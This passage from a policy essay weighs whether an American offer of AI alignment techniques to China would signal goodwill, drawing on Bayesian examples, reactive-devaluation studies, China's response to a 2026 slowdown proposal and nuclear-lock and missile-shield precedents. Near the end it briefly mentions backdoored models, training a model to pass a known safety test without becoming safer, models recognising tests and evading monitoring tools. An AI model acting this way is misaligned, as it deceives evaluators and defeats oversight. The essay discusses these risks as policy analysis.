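The rival learns more from how the sender makes the offer and what happens if the rival accepts. A government that wants public praise has little reason to make a confidential offer first. Thorbecke counts a dozen informal meetings on AI between Chinese and Western groups since 2023, and a sender could use such a meeting to find out whether its rival is interested before making a public offer. Accepting a public offer is also a fairly easy way to test the sender's sincerity. A sincere sender will start work on delivery, while one that hoped for a refusal has to deliver anyway or find an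 excuse.

### Using a technique without trusting its sender

A rival can learn a lot about a technique from the checks without learning much about the sender. Suppose an offer leaves the rival 43 percent sure that the sender is sincere, as in the last row of the earlier table. One manipulator in four would sabotage the technique, and the others would send a sound one for some other dishonest purpose. The rival's inspection passes 95 percent of sound techniques and 30 percent of sabotaged ones.

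| Hypothesis | Before the inspection | After the technique passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere sender, sound technique | 43% | 47.5% |
| Manipulator, sound technique | 43% | 47.5% |
| Manipulator, sabotaged technique | 14% | 5% |

The risk of sabotage falls by almost two thirds, but the rival's trust in the sender rises by less than 5 points. If the rival's engineers then rebuild the technique themselves, they can reduce the risk further without learning more about the sender's motives.

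### Bias against an adversary's proposals

The reasoning so far applies to a rival who weighs evidence correctly. Real people also show reactive devaluation, meaning they think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

In the 1980s, the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger and their colleagues asked American passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had proposed it, but the researchers told some people that it came from Reagan and others that it came from neutral analysts. People thought the plan was better for the United States when they believed Reagan had proposed it than when they believed Gorbachev had. Maoz, Ward, Katz and Ross (2002) used real proposals from the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations and found that Israeli Jews rated their own government's plan less favorably when told it was Palestinian.

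Participants in these experiments judged the same text, so only the supposed author can explain the difference. Some of that difference may be reasonable. Someone who doesn't understand warhead numbers can sensibly assume that Gorbachev wouldn't propose a plan that was bad for the Soviet Union, so the author's name is evidence about whatever the reader can't check. The rival's engineers can check a great deal about an alignment technique, and who offered it should matter less with every test it passes. If officials remained just as doubtful after their own engineers had rebuilt the technique and found that it worked, bias would be the better explanation.

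In *The Price of Peace*, Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun describe survey experiments with Americans on the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program. Costly signals had the most effect on the people who least needed reassurance, so they pushed opinions further apart.

Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern if people disagree about how a manipulator would behave. Suppose one official is 60 percent sure that the sender is sincere and thinks a sincere state is three times as likely as a manipulator to make this offer. The offer raises that official's confidence to 82 percent. A colleague starts at 20 percent and thinks a sincere state is only 1.1 times as likely to make the offer, because manipulators are good at imitation. The colleague's confidence rises to only 22 percent. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 60, although both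 applied the rule correctly. Any bias lies in the colleague's figure of 1.1, which might come from long experience or from a refusal to believe anything good of the other side.

Chinese institutions may well split along these lines. SCSP describes security agencies that worry about political control, economic agencies that want AI adopted quickly, and a smaller group of researchers and officials concerned with severe risks from advanced models. This last group would probably be the most interested in an alignment technique, but it appears to have much less authority than the others. The economic agencies have a target of more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030, so they have particular reason to dislike any delay.

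Passers-by and survey respondents are imperfect substitutes for such officials. They had only a short text and a name to go on, whereas a government can consult engineers, intelligence reports and people who remember how the last agreement turned out. Officials also have more to lose from being fooled, and some are suspicious by profession. Kertzer later compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of a government's bias, but a poor guide to its size. None of them tested how people react to a proposal they can examine and try out.

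### The pacing proposal of September 2026

In September 2026, Chinese officials and commentators had to respond to an American AI safety proposal. It was a company head's call to slow down rather than a state's offer of techniques.

Chinese suspicion predated the proposal. As the two governments prepared to resume official AI talks after a two-year break, Yuyuan Tantian, an affiliate of the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke reported the warning on September 10 and linked it to Washington's habit of citing national security to justify blacklists and export controls. Xi had objected in July to "overstretching the national security concept". Safety and security are easy to connect in Chinese because, as SCSP points out, the word *anquan* (安全) means both.

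The US government wasn't asking for a slowdown. On September 8, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

In an essay published on Saturday, September 12, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. The outside evaluators were the first step in his plan. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

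*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Amodei's essay called for action against smuggling and against remote access to data centers outside China. A US rule then restricted such access that November.

The Global Times replied on Sunday, before the foreign ministry did. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Without denying the danger, the editorial argued that excluding China from global innovation would make a loss of control more likely. Castillo and Chan reported that on the same day, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown.

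On Monday, September 14, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about American AI companies that had described China's progress as a threat to the United States. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, according to the English version in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese wording in CCTV4's *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (2026) is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". At least in that exchange, Guo seems to have been objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat, though an English reader might think he was accusing the Americans of exaggerating the danger of runaway AI.

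Guo's remarks the next day support this reading. Asked about the calls for a slowdown and how China assessed the risks of AI, Guo said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". Guo added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Chinese authorities had released their updated AI Safety Governance Framework that Monday, the same day as the complaint about fear-mongering. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

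Beijing has joined talks with the United States on AI despite its suspicion of American motives. When Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down. SCSP notes that Trump had written beforehand that AI should stay "exactly where it is" and that China thought so too. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* reports that the two governments had formalized their talks as a bilateral mechanism by early November.

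This episode is weak evidence about how China would receive an offer of alignment techniques. A country that agrees to slow down gives up progress, and loses more if the other side cheats, whereas it can use a test for deceptive behavior and carry on as before. Amodei also combined the call for cooperation with a call for chip controls, so nobody can tell how Beijing would have answered the call for cooperation alone. Public statements may also differ from what officials think in private, especially ten days before a summit.

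The reaction shows how quickly Chinese commentators looked past the safety argument to the sender's other demands. It also suggests that they wouldn't always treat companies and the government as separate senders. One of the experts in Qi's report said the companies and the politicians shared the underlying aim of preserving American dominance. Stan reported a reason given by Liu Shaoshan, a researcher at a Shenzhen institute, who said that once people describe AI as deciding a nation's security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Chinese commentators would probably raise the same objection to a technique that Anthropic or OpenAI developed and Washington offered.

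### Beijing's reasons for suspicion

Reactive devaluation can't explain all of this, because the Chinese critics could point to what the Americans had written and done. Amodei said the aim was to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", according to The News International. In a separate paper on 2028, Anthropic described a favorable future in which democracies hold "a commanding lead", and to achieve it recommended tighter limits on Chinese laboratories' access to computing power and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, whom Stan quotes, described the essay fairly when he complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it would gain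 commercially if they fell behind.

American proposals for a bargain can also sound like threats. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts that China won't sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so he argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI in order to get a mutual deal.

The accusations of copying are harder to interpret. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China replied that Washington wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News. If Chinese companies did copy on a large scale, even a sincere American government would complain, so the accusation is weak evidence of American motives. If they didn't, the accusation looks like a pretext. Officials in Beijing may be better placed than outsiders to know which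 is true. Either way, they might wonder why a country that accuses them of stealing its technology would give them some of it for free. Gorbachev raised a similar doubt when Reagan offered to share missile defenses.

Export controls are real evidence of hostile intent, but not proof of it. A state that seeks dominance would almost certainly restrict chip sales. A state content with mutual security might also do so, if it feared what the Chinese military would do with the chips. Suppose the chances are 0.9 for a manipulator and 0.5 for a sincere state. A Chinese official who was 60 percent sure of American sincerity should then lower that to

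0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.3 / 0.66 = 0.45

Now the United States offers an alignment technique. The official thinks a sincere state is twice as likely as a manipulator to make such an offer, whether or not it has imposed chip controls, so the official's estimate that the United States is sincere rises to about 63 percent. The offer would have been good evidence of sincerity in a friendlier setting, but here it does little more than offset the effect of the controls on that estimate.

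## What happened when nuclear rivals offered protective technology

The United States has several times considered helping a nuclear rival with protective technology while restricting other exports to it. In the early 1960s it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. In the 1980s President Reagan repeatedly offered to share a missile shield that did not exist. In the 1990s China asked for PALs and the United States refused. Pakistan later accepted American training and equipment for guarding its weapons but was wary of American locks.

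A lock on nuclear weapons makes a rival's own weapons safer, much as an alignment technique would make its AI safer. Reagan's proposed missile shield is a looser comparison, since it would have protected the Soviet Union from other countries' missiles. But American note-takers recorded the Soviet leader's response to Reagan, and there is much less evidence of how recipients interpreted the other offers.

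Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied the three lock cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and compared them with American help in securing Russian warheads after 1991. He used archives and 20 interviews to find out why some transfers worked and others didn't.

### Telling Moscow about locks, 1961 to 1963

The United States developed PALs because it was worried about its own weapons. Many were at allied bases in Europe, where a few American guards might have been all that kept an allied officer from using one. According to the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962), a memorandum of May 22, 1962, gave President Kennedy several options for installing PALs. By June 6, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had a crash program for the weapons in Europe.

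In December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. Americans also spread the idea through contacts in Chicago and through Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control.

The United States gave up very little. The Soviet Union received general information about what the locks did, but no working device. The information was still useful, because engineers can look for a solution with more confidence when they know someone else has found one.

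Some Americans objected that Moscow might be more willing to put weapons on alert if they were safer. The Soviet Union stored many warheads apart from their missiles, a crude but effective safeguard. Suppose that locks cut the yearly chance of unauthorized use from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for each weapon on alert. If Moscow then kept 1,000 weapons on alert instead of 100, the total risk would be the same, and the Soviet Union could attack faster.

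Soviet forces later adopted coded locks. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both countries' command systems, described the blocking devices on Soviet missiles. It is hard to tell how much the American disclosures influenced their adoption. Soviet leaders had always kept tight political control over their military, and they might have wanted locks even if McNaughton had never spoken.

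There is even less evidence that the disclosures changed Moscow's opinion of American intentions. The superpowers set up a hotline and signed a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, but the missile crisis gave both strong reasons to do so anyway. A Soviet analyst could also have explained the speech without assuming goodwill. Washington had already decided to install the locks, it wanted to reassure its allies, and an unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

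McNaughton's speech could have made the United States look frightened, since it effectively admitted that American weapons had needed better locks. But he announced the remedy along with the problem, so a Soviet listener could equally have concluded that the Americans were getting their arsenal under control.

### China's request, 1990 to 1999

China asked for the technology. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that scientific cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. China was a latecomer to all these fields and "eager to learn". By the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons scientists were also visiting one another.

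By asking for permissive action links (PALs), China suggested that it took unauthorized use of nuclear weapons seriously and that its own safeguards could be better. But China would have made the same request if it had wanted to learn how to defeat the locks on American weapons, so American officials couldn't infer much about its motives.

The United States was afraid of exposing its own locks. A general description had been enough in 1962, but by the 1990s permissive action links (PALs) were sophisticated devices built deep into the weapon. Anyone who knew how such a lock resisted tampering might also work out how to bypass it. The United States would have had to weigh a somewhat safer Chinese arsenal against a possible weakness in its own.

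The Chinese knew that their visitors were gathering intelligence. Danny Stillman, one of the most frequent visitors, had run the intelligence division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The Chinese let him tour their nuclear facilities anyway, perhaps partly because they wanted Washington to know how advanced their program was. A government may therefore accept contact that it knows helps foreign spies if it also has something to gain.

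American politicians were less tolerant. In 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing information about the most advanced American warheads. A group of Stanford scholars disputed much of the report's evidence and reasoning, but the exchanges between the weapons laboratories ended, and China didn't get the locks.

The scandal also meant that an American official who proposed sharing locks with China in 2000 would have risked their career. That risk would have made the proposal stronger evidence of the official's sincerity than the same proposal in 1994, but it would also have made officials much less likely to propose it.

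Cooperation on less sensitive matters recovered for a time. According to NTI (2026), the two countries opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both sides still met at the center in July 2026 as part of a dialogue that began in 2018.

### What Pakistan accepted, 1998 to 2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that militants, or insiders who sympathized with them, might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. They considered offering Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. But sharing PALs raised legal problems because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, and it could also have revealed secrets about American weapons.

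Some Pakistanis feared that an American lock would contain a kill switch, a hidden way for Washington to disable their weapons. They also suspected that American questions about security were a "fishing expedition" to find out where the weapons were and how to reach them.

Pakistan had recent reason to suspect that American locks might contain a kill switch. In 1990 the United States had cut off military aid over Pakistan's nuclear program and withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. In November 2001 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that an American unit was preparing to seize Pakistani warheads if the government lost control of them. The United States would have wanted Pakistan to have good locks whether it was worried only about terrorists or wanted to be able to turn the arsenal off. A kill switch would have been most useful in a war with India, when Pakistan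 would depend on its weapons most.

Pakistan did accept more basic help. David Sanger and William Broad of *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 on a secret program that included training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistani officials were reluctant to show the Americans where or how they used the equipment.

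Pakistan accepted American equipment for guarding its nuclear sites but avoided devices closer to the weapons, which would have required more trust in their maker. Goggles can't disable a warhead, and Pakistan could use them without telling the United States where its warheads were. It could therefore accept this kind of help without deciding whether the United States was a friend.

#### Should anyone help a nuclear newcomer?

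Pakistan also raised a general problem that Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou had modeled in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996). When a country acquires nuclear weapons, the United States can condemn it, strike its arsenal or help make the arsenal safe. Helping reduces the risk of an accident or theft, but it also rewards the newcomer and may make other countries more willing to build a bomb if they expect the same treatment. In Feaver and Niou's model, the best choice depends on what kind of country the newcomer is and how far its program has advanced.

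An invented example shows the trade-off between the first and third options. Suppose that if the United States always refuses to help, one new country builds nuclear weapons and has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident. With American help, each new nuclear state has a 4 percent chance. If the prospect of help encourages a second country to build weapons, the expected number of accidents is 0.08, still below the 0.1 under refusal. With a third country, the number rises to 0.12, and helping does more harm than good.

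An established nuclear power is tempted to threaten to withhold protective technology from any country that builds a bomb, and then to provide it anyway. Once a country has the bomb, withholding the technology can't prevent that, and an unsafe arsenal endangers everyone. Other would-be nuclear powers can see this too, so they may not believe the threat.

This objection is weaker for the United States and China in AI, because both already build advanced systems and neither needs a promise of safety help to start. Help could still make a smaller country more willing to enter the race, or a rival less afraid of moving fast. Feaver and Niou ask when the sender should help, which is a separate question from what the recipient will conclude about the sender. Pakistan's government could suspect that the technology contains a kill switch even if their reasoning supports offering it.

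### Reagan's offer to share a missile shield

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for stopping nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet leaders feared that it would let the United States strike first and use the shield against whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. Within days, Reagan suggested that a future president could give the same defense to Moscow, to prove that nobody needed the missiles any longer. The idea surprised his own advisers, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018). "We thought it was wacko," said Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency.

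#### Geneva, 1985

Reagan made the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev in person at their first summit, in Geneva. According to the American account of the November 20, 1985, session, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan said that whoever developed a workable defense would share it, and that Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories to check that nobody was building offensive weapons there.

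Gorbachev said he would agree to open laboratories only if the two countries first banned space weapons. He thought weapons in orbit might be able to hit targets on the ground, whatever their builders intended, and that Moscow could never rule this out. He also questioned whether Reagan was sincere about sharing, since the United States didn't share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

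Just before that, Gorbachev had asked, with some emotion, why Reagan wouldn't believe him when he said the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan replied that no individual could ask the American people to rely on personal faith instead of a sound defense. The answer was reasonable, but it applied equally to Reagan's own promise, which asked Gorbachev to stake Soviet security on the word of a president who would leave office in little more than three years.

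Later in the session, Reagan asked whether his willingness to share the research didn't address Soviet suspicions. Gorbachev said that Reagan already had the Soviet assessment, and afterwards asked him not to treat the Soviets as "simple people".

#### The search for a way to share

Reagan seems to have meant what he said. At a White House meeting on June 12, 1986, he said that the United States did not want a first-strike capability but that the Soviets "probably will not believe us", according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Planning Group Meeting*. According to the written summary of his position, he attributed Soviet opposition to genuine fear and asked for a new proposal to counter it.

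That summary, which also appears in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, made the promise more specific. Each side would invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy a defense until the two sides had agreed on missile reductions, and each would share its system once jointly observed tests had shown that it worked. Sharing would therefore come only after years of research, successful testing and a major treaty.

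Meanwhile, nobody had worked out how to do it. The Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*, from the same year, list among the administration's tasks to "figure out a way to share the benefits" with the Soviets. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, had proposed that the two countries jointly control the defenses in space. That summer, Poindexter told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that an interagency group had rejected the proposal. Joint control might have let the Soviets covertly disable the system or given them information they could use to develop countermeasures.

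The group also drew up criteria for judging other proposals. Any sharing had to protect American intelligence sources, leave the system invulnerable to countermeasures, show credibly that the United States did not seek superiority, and be consistent with American technology transfer policy. These requirements were difficult to satisfy together because Washington would probably have had to reveal a great deal about the system to convince Moscow, and the more it revealed, the easier the system would have been to defeat.

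#### Reykjavik, 1986

Gorbachev gave his best-known answer at the next summit, in Reykjavik on October 11, 1986. Reagan had said that the United States wanted everyone to have the defense and that developing it wouldn't take ten years. He then suggested that both sides go ahead, and that the Soviets could share theirs if it turned out to be better.

According to the American record, another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian, Gorbachev said he was sorry but could not take Reagan seriously about sharing. He said the United States wouldn't give the Soviets "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories", and that handing over the products of high technology would be a second American Revolution, which would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev said he didn't think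 Reagan knew what the project contained.

Reagan repeated his offers in the final session and made a personal plea, to which Gorbachev answered that "they will call me a fool in Moscow", according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). By then the two leaders had come close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The summit failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI tests to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2018).

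### Why the promise carried little weight

Reagan's promise gave Moscow little evidence of his intentions, because a president who planned a first strike could have made it too, to keep the Soviets calm while the United States built the shield. In his memoirs, Gorbachev wondered whether SDI was science fiction, a trick to make the Soviet Union more forthcoming, or an attempt to lull it while the Americans prepared a first strike.

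Even a Soviet leader who was certain of Reagan's sincerity had reason to discount the offer. Suppose the shield had a 50 percent chance of working, a later president had a 50 percent chance of wanting to keep the promise, and such a president had a 40 percent chance of getting the transfer past Congress and the Pentagon. The Soviet Union would have had a 10 percent chance of receiving a working shield and a 40 percent chance of facing an American one without having its own. These numbers are invented, but a Soviet planner would have had to expect a very cooperative Washington to consider the first outcome more likely than the second.

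Gorbachev's point about milk factories is relevant to the last two numbers. Export controls showed what the American government did when it could choose whether to share technology, and they covered equipment far less sensitive than a missile shield. Whether Reagan personally wanted to share mattered little, because officials would have had to overturn the existing policy to carry out his promise, and nobody had started to change it. Gorbachev presumably didn't know that the White House's criteria required any sharing to comply with that policy, but he had guessed the problem correctly.

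The promise to share the shield may also have made it more frightening, because it implied that the United States expected the shield to work. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, writes that the program had few if any technical accomplishments by 1986. But Gorbachev's military advisers told him that the United States was four or five years ahead in research on space-based defenses, and that the Americans thought a layered defense should let through at most 0.1 percent of attacking missiles. Soviet scientists were more skeptical, and Yonas thinks the arms industry had an interest in exaggerating because it wanted money for similar projects. After hearing the briefings and Reagan's confident offers, Gorbachev could easily have concluded that the shield was real but that the United States would not share it.

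The parts of Reagan's offer that limited the United States were more likely to make it believable than the promise to share. At Reykjavik he was ready to delay deployment until both countries had eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev wanted an immediate limit on testing. Reagan refused because he thought it would cripple a program that he sincerely believed would end the danger of nuclear war. So his refusal wasn't good evidence that he wanted superiority, although it must have looked that way to Moscow.

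The Soviet Union also had trouble being believed in 1986. In January Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and Adelman called the plan "largely propaganda". He was partly right, because the Soviet officials who drafted it thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse and expected to score propaganda points. But Gorbachev meant it as a way to restart the talks. In April he asked visiting American congressmen why, if it was propaganda, they didn't test his intentions by accepting. In both countries, an apparently sincere leader made an offer that many of his own officials considered unworkable or a maneuver. A model that treats the sender as a single actor, either benign or dominance-seeking, leaves out this division. The rival has to judge both what the leader wants and whether the rest of the government will go along.

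A failed offer can also give hardliners in the sender's government an argument against the next one. At a White House meeting after the rejection, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued against trading away any part of SDI and reminded colleagues that they had offered ten years of non-deployment, "plus sharing, and were scorned", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*.

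In 1987, Gorbachev stopped tying a treaty on intermediate-range missiles to SDI, and arms control recovered without the United States sharing any of the technology. According to the museum's history of SDI, he knew Congress was cutting the program's budget, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov had assured him that the technology was far from complete. His fear of SDI seems to have eased because he learned more about American capabilities, and there is little sign that Reagan's promise contributed.

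### What the four cases have in common

| Case | What one side offered or requested, and how | Cost to the United States | How the rival saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | General information about locks, through a speech and informal contacts | Very low | Little direct evidence | Soviet forces later adopted coded locks |
| China, 1990–99 | China asked for locks during contacts between weapons scientists | Possible exposure of American locks | China knew that the contacts also served American intelligence | The US refused, and laboratory exchanges ended after the Cox report |
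| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | American officials considered locks and offered basic security aid | Almost $100 million by 2007 for basic aid | Fear of a kill switch and of spying | Pakistan took the basic aid |
| Missile shield, 1983–86 | Reagan promised a future system, in public and at summits | Nothing at the time | Gorbachev did not believe it | Neither side shared a shield, and later treaties did not depend on sharing |

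Ding explains the lock cases by arguing that sharing complex devices requires established technical cooperation. General information, which a speech can deliver, may be enough for a simple technology. A modern lock also requires know-how that engineers pass on by working together, such as how to fit it to a particular warhead without making the warhead less reliable. The engineers need to know each other well enough to recognize which details they can safely discuss. American and Russian laboratories built such relationships after 1991, but contacts with China were more fragile and those with Pakistan hardly existed.

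RAND similarly concludes from the history of permissive action links (PALs) that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. This implies that governments should start such contacts before they have anything sensitive to share.

These four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and less of an enemy than before, so it had more reason to accept help and Washington had less reason to withhold it. China was becoming more of a rival just as its scientists were asking for nuclear weapon locks. Good relations between governments may have led to both the technical cooperation and the transfers.

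More importantly, Ding's study tests whether a transfer was feasible, not whether an offer built trust. The Soviet Union could have copied the idea of a coded lock and still believed that the United States was planning a first strike. Pakistan took helicopters from a government it suspected of wanting to steal its warheads. To find out whether the 1962 disclosures reassured Moscow, a historian would need Soviet assessments of American intentions from before and after, and a way to separate the disclosures' effect from that of the missile crisis. The SDI conversations are better evidence on trust, but they concern a promise that most governments would have doubted.

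### What carries over to AI

Alignment techniques are mostly software, which removes some of the obstacles in the nuclear cases. Americans could deliver goggles to Pakistan without visiting a warhead, but someone would have had to adapt a lock to the warhead. Chinese engineers can run a test for deceptive behavior without letting in any outsiders. A recipient would still have reason to fear a kill switch if a technique included a trained model, because the model could contain a hidden backdoor.

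Many alignment techniques are also already public, whereas McNaughton's audience learned something new. If an American official offered China reinforcement learning from human feedback today, the offer would transfer nothing, because Chinese companies can already read the papers. It would be weaker evidence of goodwill than even a disclosure that gave up little in 1962. To be worth noticing, an offer has to include something unpublished, such as private test questions, records of failures in unreleased models, or the time of people who know how to interpret ambiguous results.

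That material is more like the locks of the 1990s. A developer that knows the questions in a safety test can train a model to pass it without making the model safer, and an attacker who knows what a monitoring tool looks for can try to avoid it. An American laboratory would therefore worry about its own systems as weapons designers worried about their locks. Ding's finding may apply here too. Code conveys more of the necessary knowledge than a speech can, but engineers would probably still have to teach in person the experience needed to judge whether a model has recognized a test.

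The largest difference from PALs is that some alignment techniques make AI systems more capable. A coded lock may let a government keep more bombs ready, but it doesn't make a bomb more powerful. RAND's reason for preferring to avoid technical cooperation is therefore stronger for AI than it was for PALs. The added capability can make an offer better evidence of good intent, but it would also give critics in Congress a much better argument than opponents of sharing locks had.

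The American government owned its nuclear locks and could decide what to say about them, but private companies hold most of the unpublished alignment work. A president who promised that work to Beijing might have to persuade or compel the companies to hand it over. Chinese officials could reasonably ask, as Gorbachev did, whether the person making the offer could deliver.

China could also point to chip controls, as Gorbachev pointed to America's refusal to share even milk factories. But the contradiction is less severe if the offer is a finished test. Gorbachev had to imagine a future president overriding export controls to hand over the most advanced weapon in the American arsenal. The United States could immediately send China a working test while still refusing to sell it any advanced chips. The chip controls would remain a reason to doubt American goodwill, but Chinese engineers could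 try the test without resolving that doubt.

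## How the form of the offer changes what it signals

Chinese officials would interpret a working test for deceptive AI behavior differently if the US Treasury secretary announced it on television than if a company's engineers sent it to their counterparts in Shanghai. Their interpretation would also change if Washington wanted Chinese incident reports in return. The offering state chooses these details and can sometimes use them to make its offer look less like panic or a trick.

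### Who makes the offer, and who hears about it

Only a government can commit the state, so an official offer is better evidence of national policy than one from a company or a group of scientists. It is also better evidence that the government is alarmed, and it gives a suspicious rival more reason to look for a hidden purpose.

Offers from scientists arouse the least suspicion but reveal little about their government. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. They would probably keep working together under either a benign president or one seeking dominance, so another joint paper wouldn't help Beijing tell which it faced. Beijing would learn more if Washington banned such work, or began to encourage it after years of discouraging it.

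A company has the unpublished methods and the engineers who understand them, but it may also want customers or hope to make its own test the standard. If it needs its government's permission to send the test, Beijing can treat that permission as a signal from the government.

A regional government could make an offer too. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try cooperation first if Washington was slow, and that others could then build on the trust and rules it had established. California has influence over the many AI companies based there, but not over the Pentagon or the Commerce Department. Its offer could spread a useful method without changing Beijing's opinion of Washington.

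A public offer is more embarrassing to withdraw, which makes it somewhat more believable. But it shows the government's alarm to allies, investors and voters, and gives the rival reason to suspect propaganda. In private, the government can describe a specific failure in an American model without frightening the public, and the rival can accept help without looking dependent, though a later government can deny that the offer existed. The two states can get some of the advantages of each by settling the terms in private and announcing them afterwards.

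### What the sender gives, and when

A gift may be stronger evidence of goodwill than a trade because the sender gets nothing back, but the rival has to work out why anyone would give something valuable to a competitor. Officials in Beijing who would be suspicious of a free alignment test could easily understand why Washington would trade it for data on Chinese AI accidents. The rival learns little about the sender's intentions from a trade in which both sides get as much as they give, because a state seeking dominance would make the same trade. It may learn more about the sender's fears from what the sender asks for. A state that asks only for data on AI systems copying themselves, for example, has probably seen something that worries it.

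A general idea, such as comparing a model's account of its actions with a log of what it did, can't contain a backdoor and gives away few secrets, but offering it is weak evidence of anything. A working tool requires the sender to give up more and lets the rival's engineers see whether it works, but it might contain a backdoor. If the rival would rather rebuild the tool, the sender could supply a few hundred test cases and its own results for the rival to check its version against. If Ding is right that complex transfers require established technical contact, engineers from both sides would still need to discuss the cases where their results differed.

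The offer also looks different depending on who is ahead. A leading state has an advantage to lose, so its offer is a stronger sign of goodwill, but the rival may suspect that it wants to preserve its lead. A state that is behind gives away little that the leader needs. If it urges the leader to adopt long safety tests, the leader will probably suspect that it wants time to catch up.

A state can be ahead in one part of safety and behind in another. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that technical research on the safety of the most advanced AI is long established in the United States and newer in China. But China has spent four years building the world's most detailed AI regulations, with mandatory registration and testing of models. Chinese officials who offered to explain that system would do so from a position of strength, even though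 Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips.

The sender can also make one large offer or a series of small ones. Suppose the rival is 30 percent sure that the sender is benign, and that a benign sender is 1.5 times as likely as a dominance-seeking one to take any given small step. If the steps are independent, four of them raise the rival's confidence to 68 percent, about as much as one large step that a benign sender is five times as likely to take. But a patient manipulator that takes the first step may be certain to take the other three. In that case the later steps give the rival no new evidence, and its confidence stays at the 39 percent it reached after the first.

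The table gives the likely direction of each effect. Nobody has measured them.

| Choice | As evidence of goodwill | As a sign of fear | As a possible trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government rather than scientists | Stronger | Stronger | More suspicious |
| Public rather than private | Stronger if withdrawal would be costly | Visible to everyone | Could be propaganda |
| Gift rather than exchange | Stronger | Stronger, since nothing else explains it | More suspicious |
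| Working tool rather than concept | Stronger | Depends on what the tool tests for | Could hide a fault, but engineers can check |
| Made while ahead rather than behind | Stronger | Suggests trouble with the sender's own AI | Could be an attempt to keep the lead |
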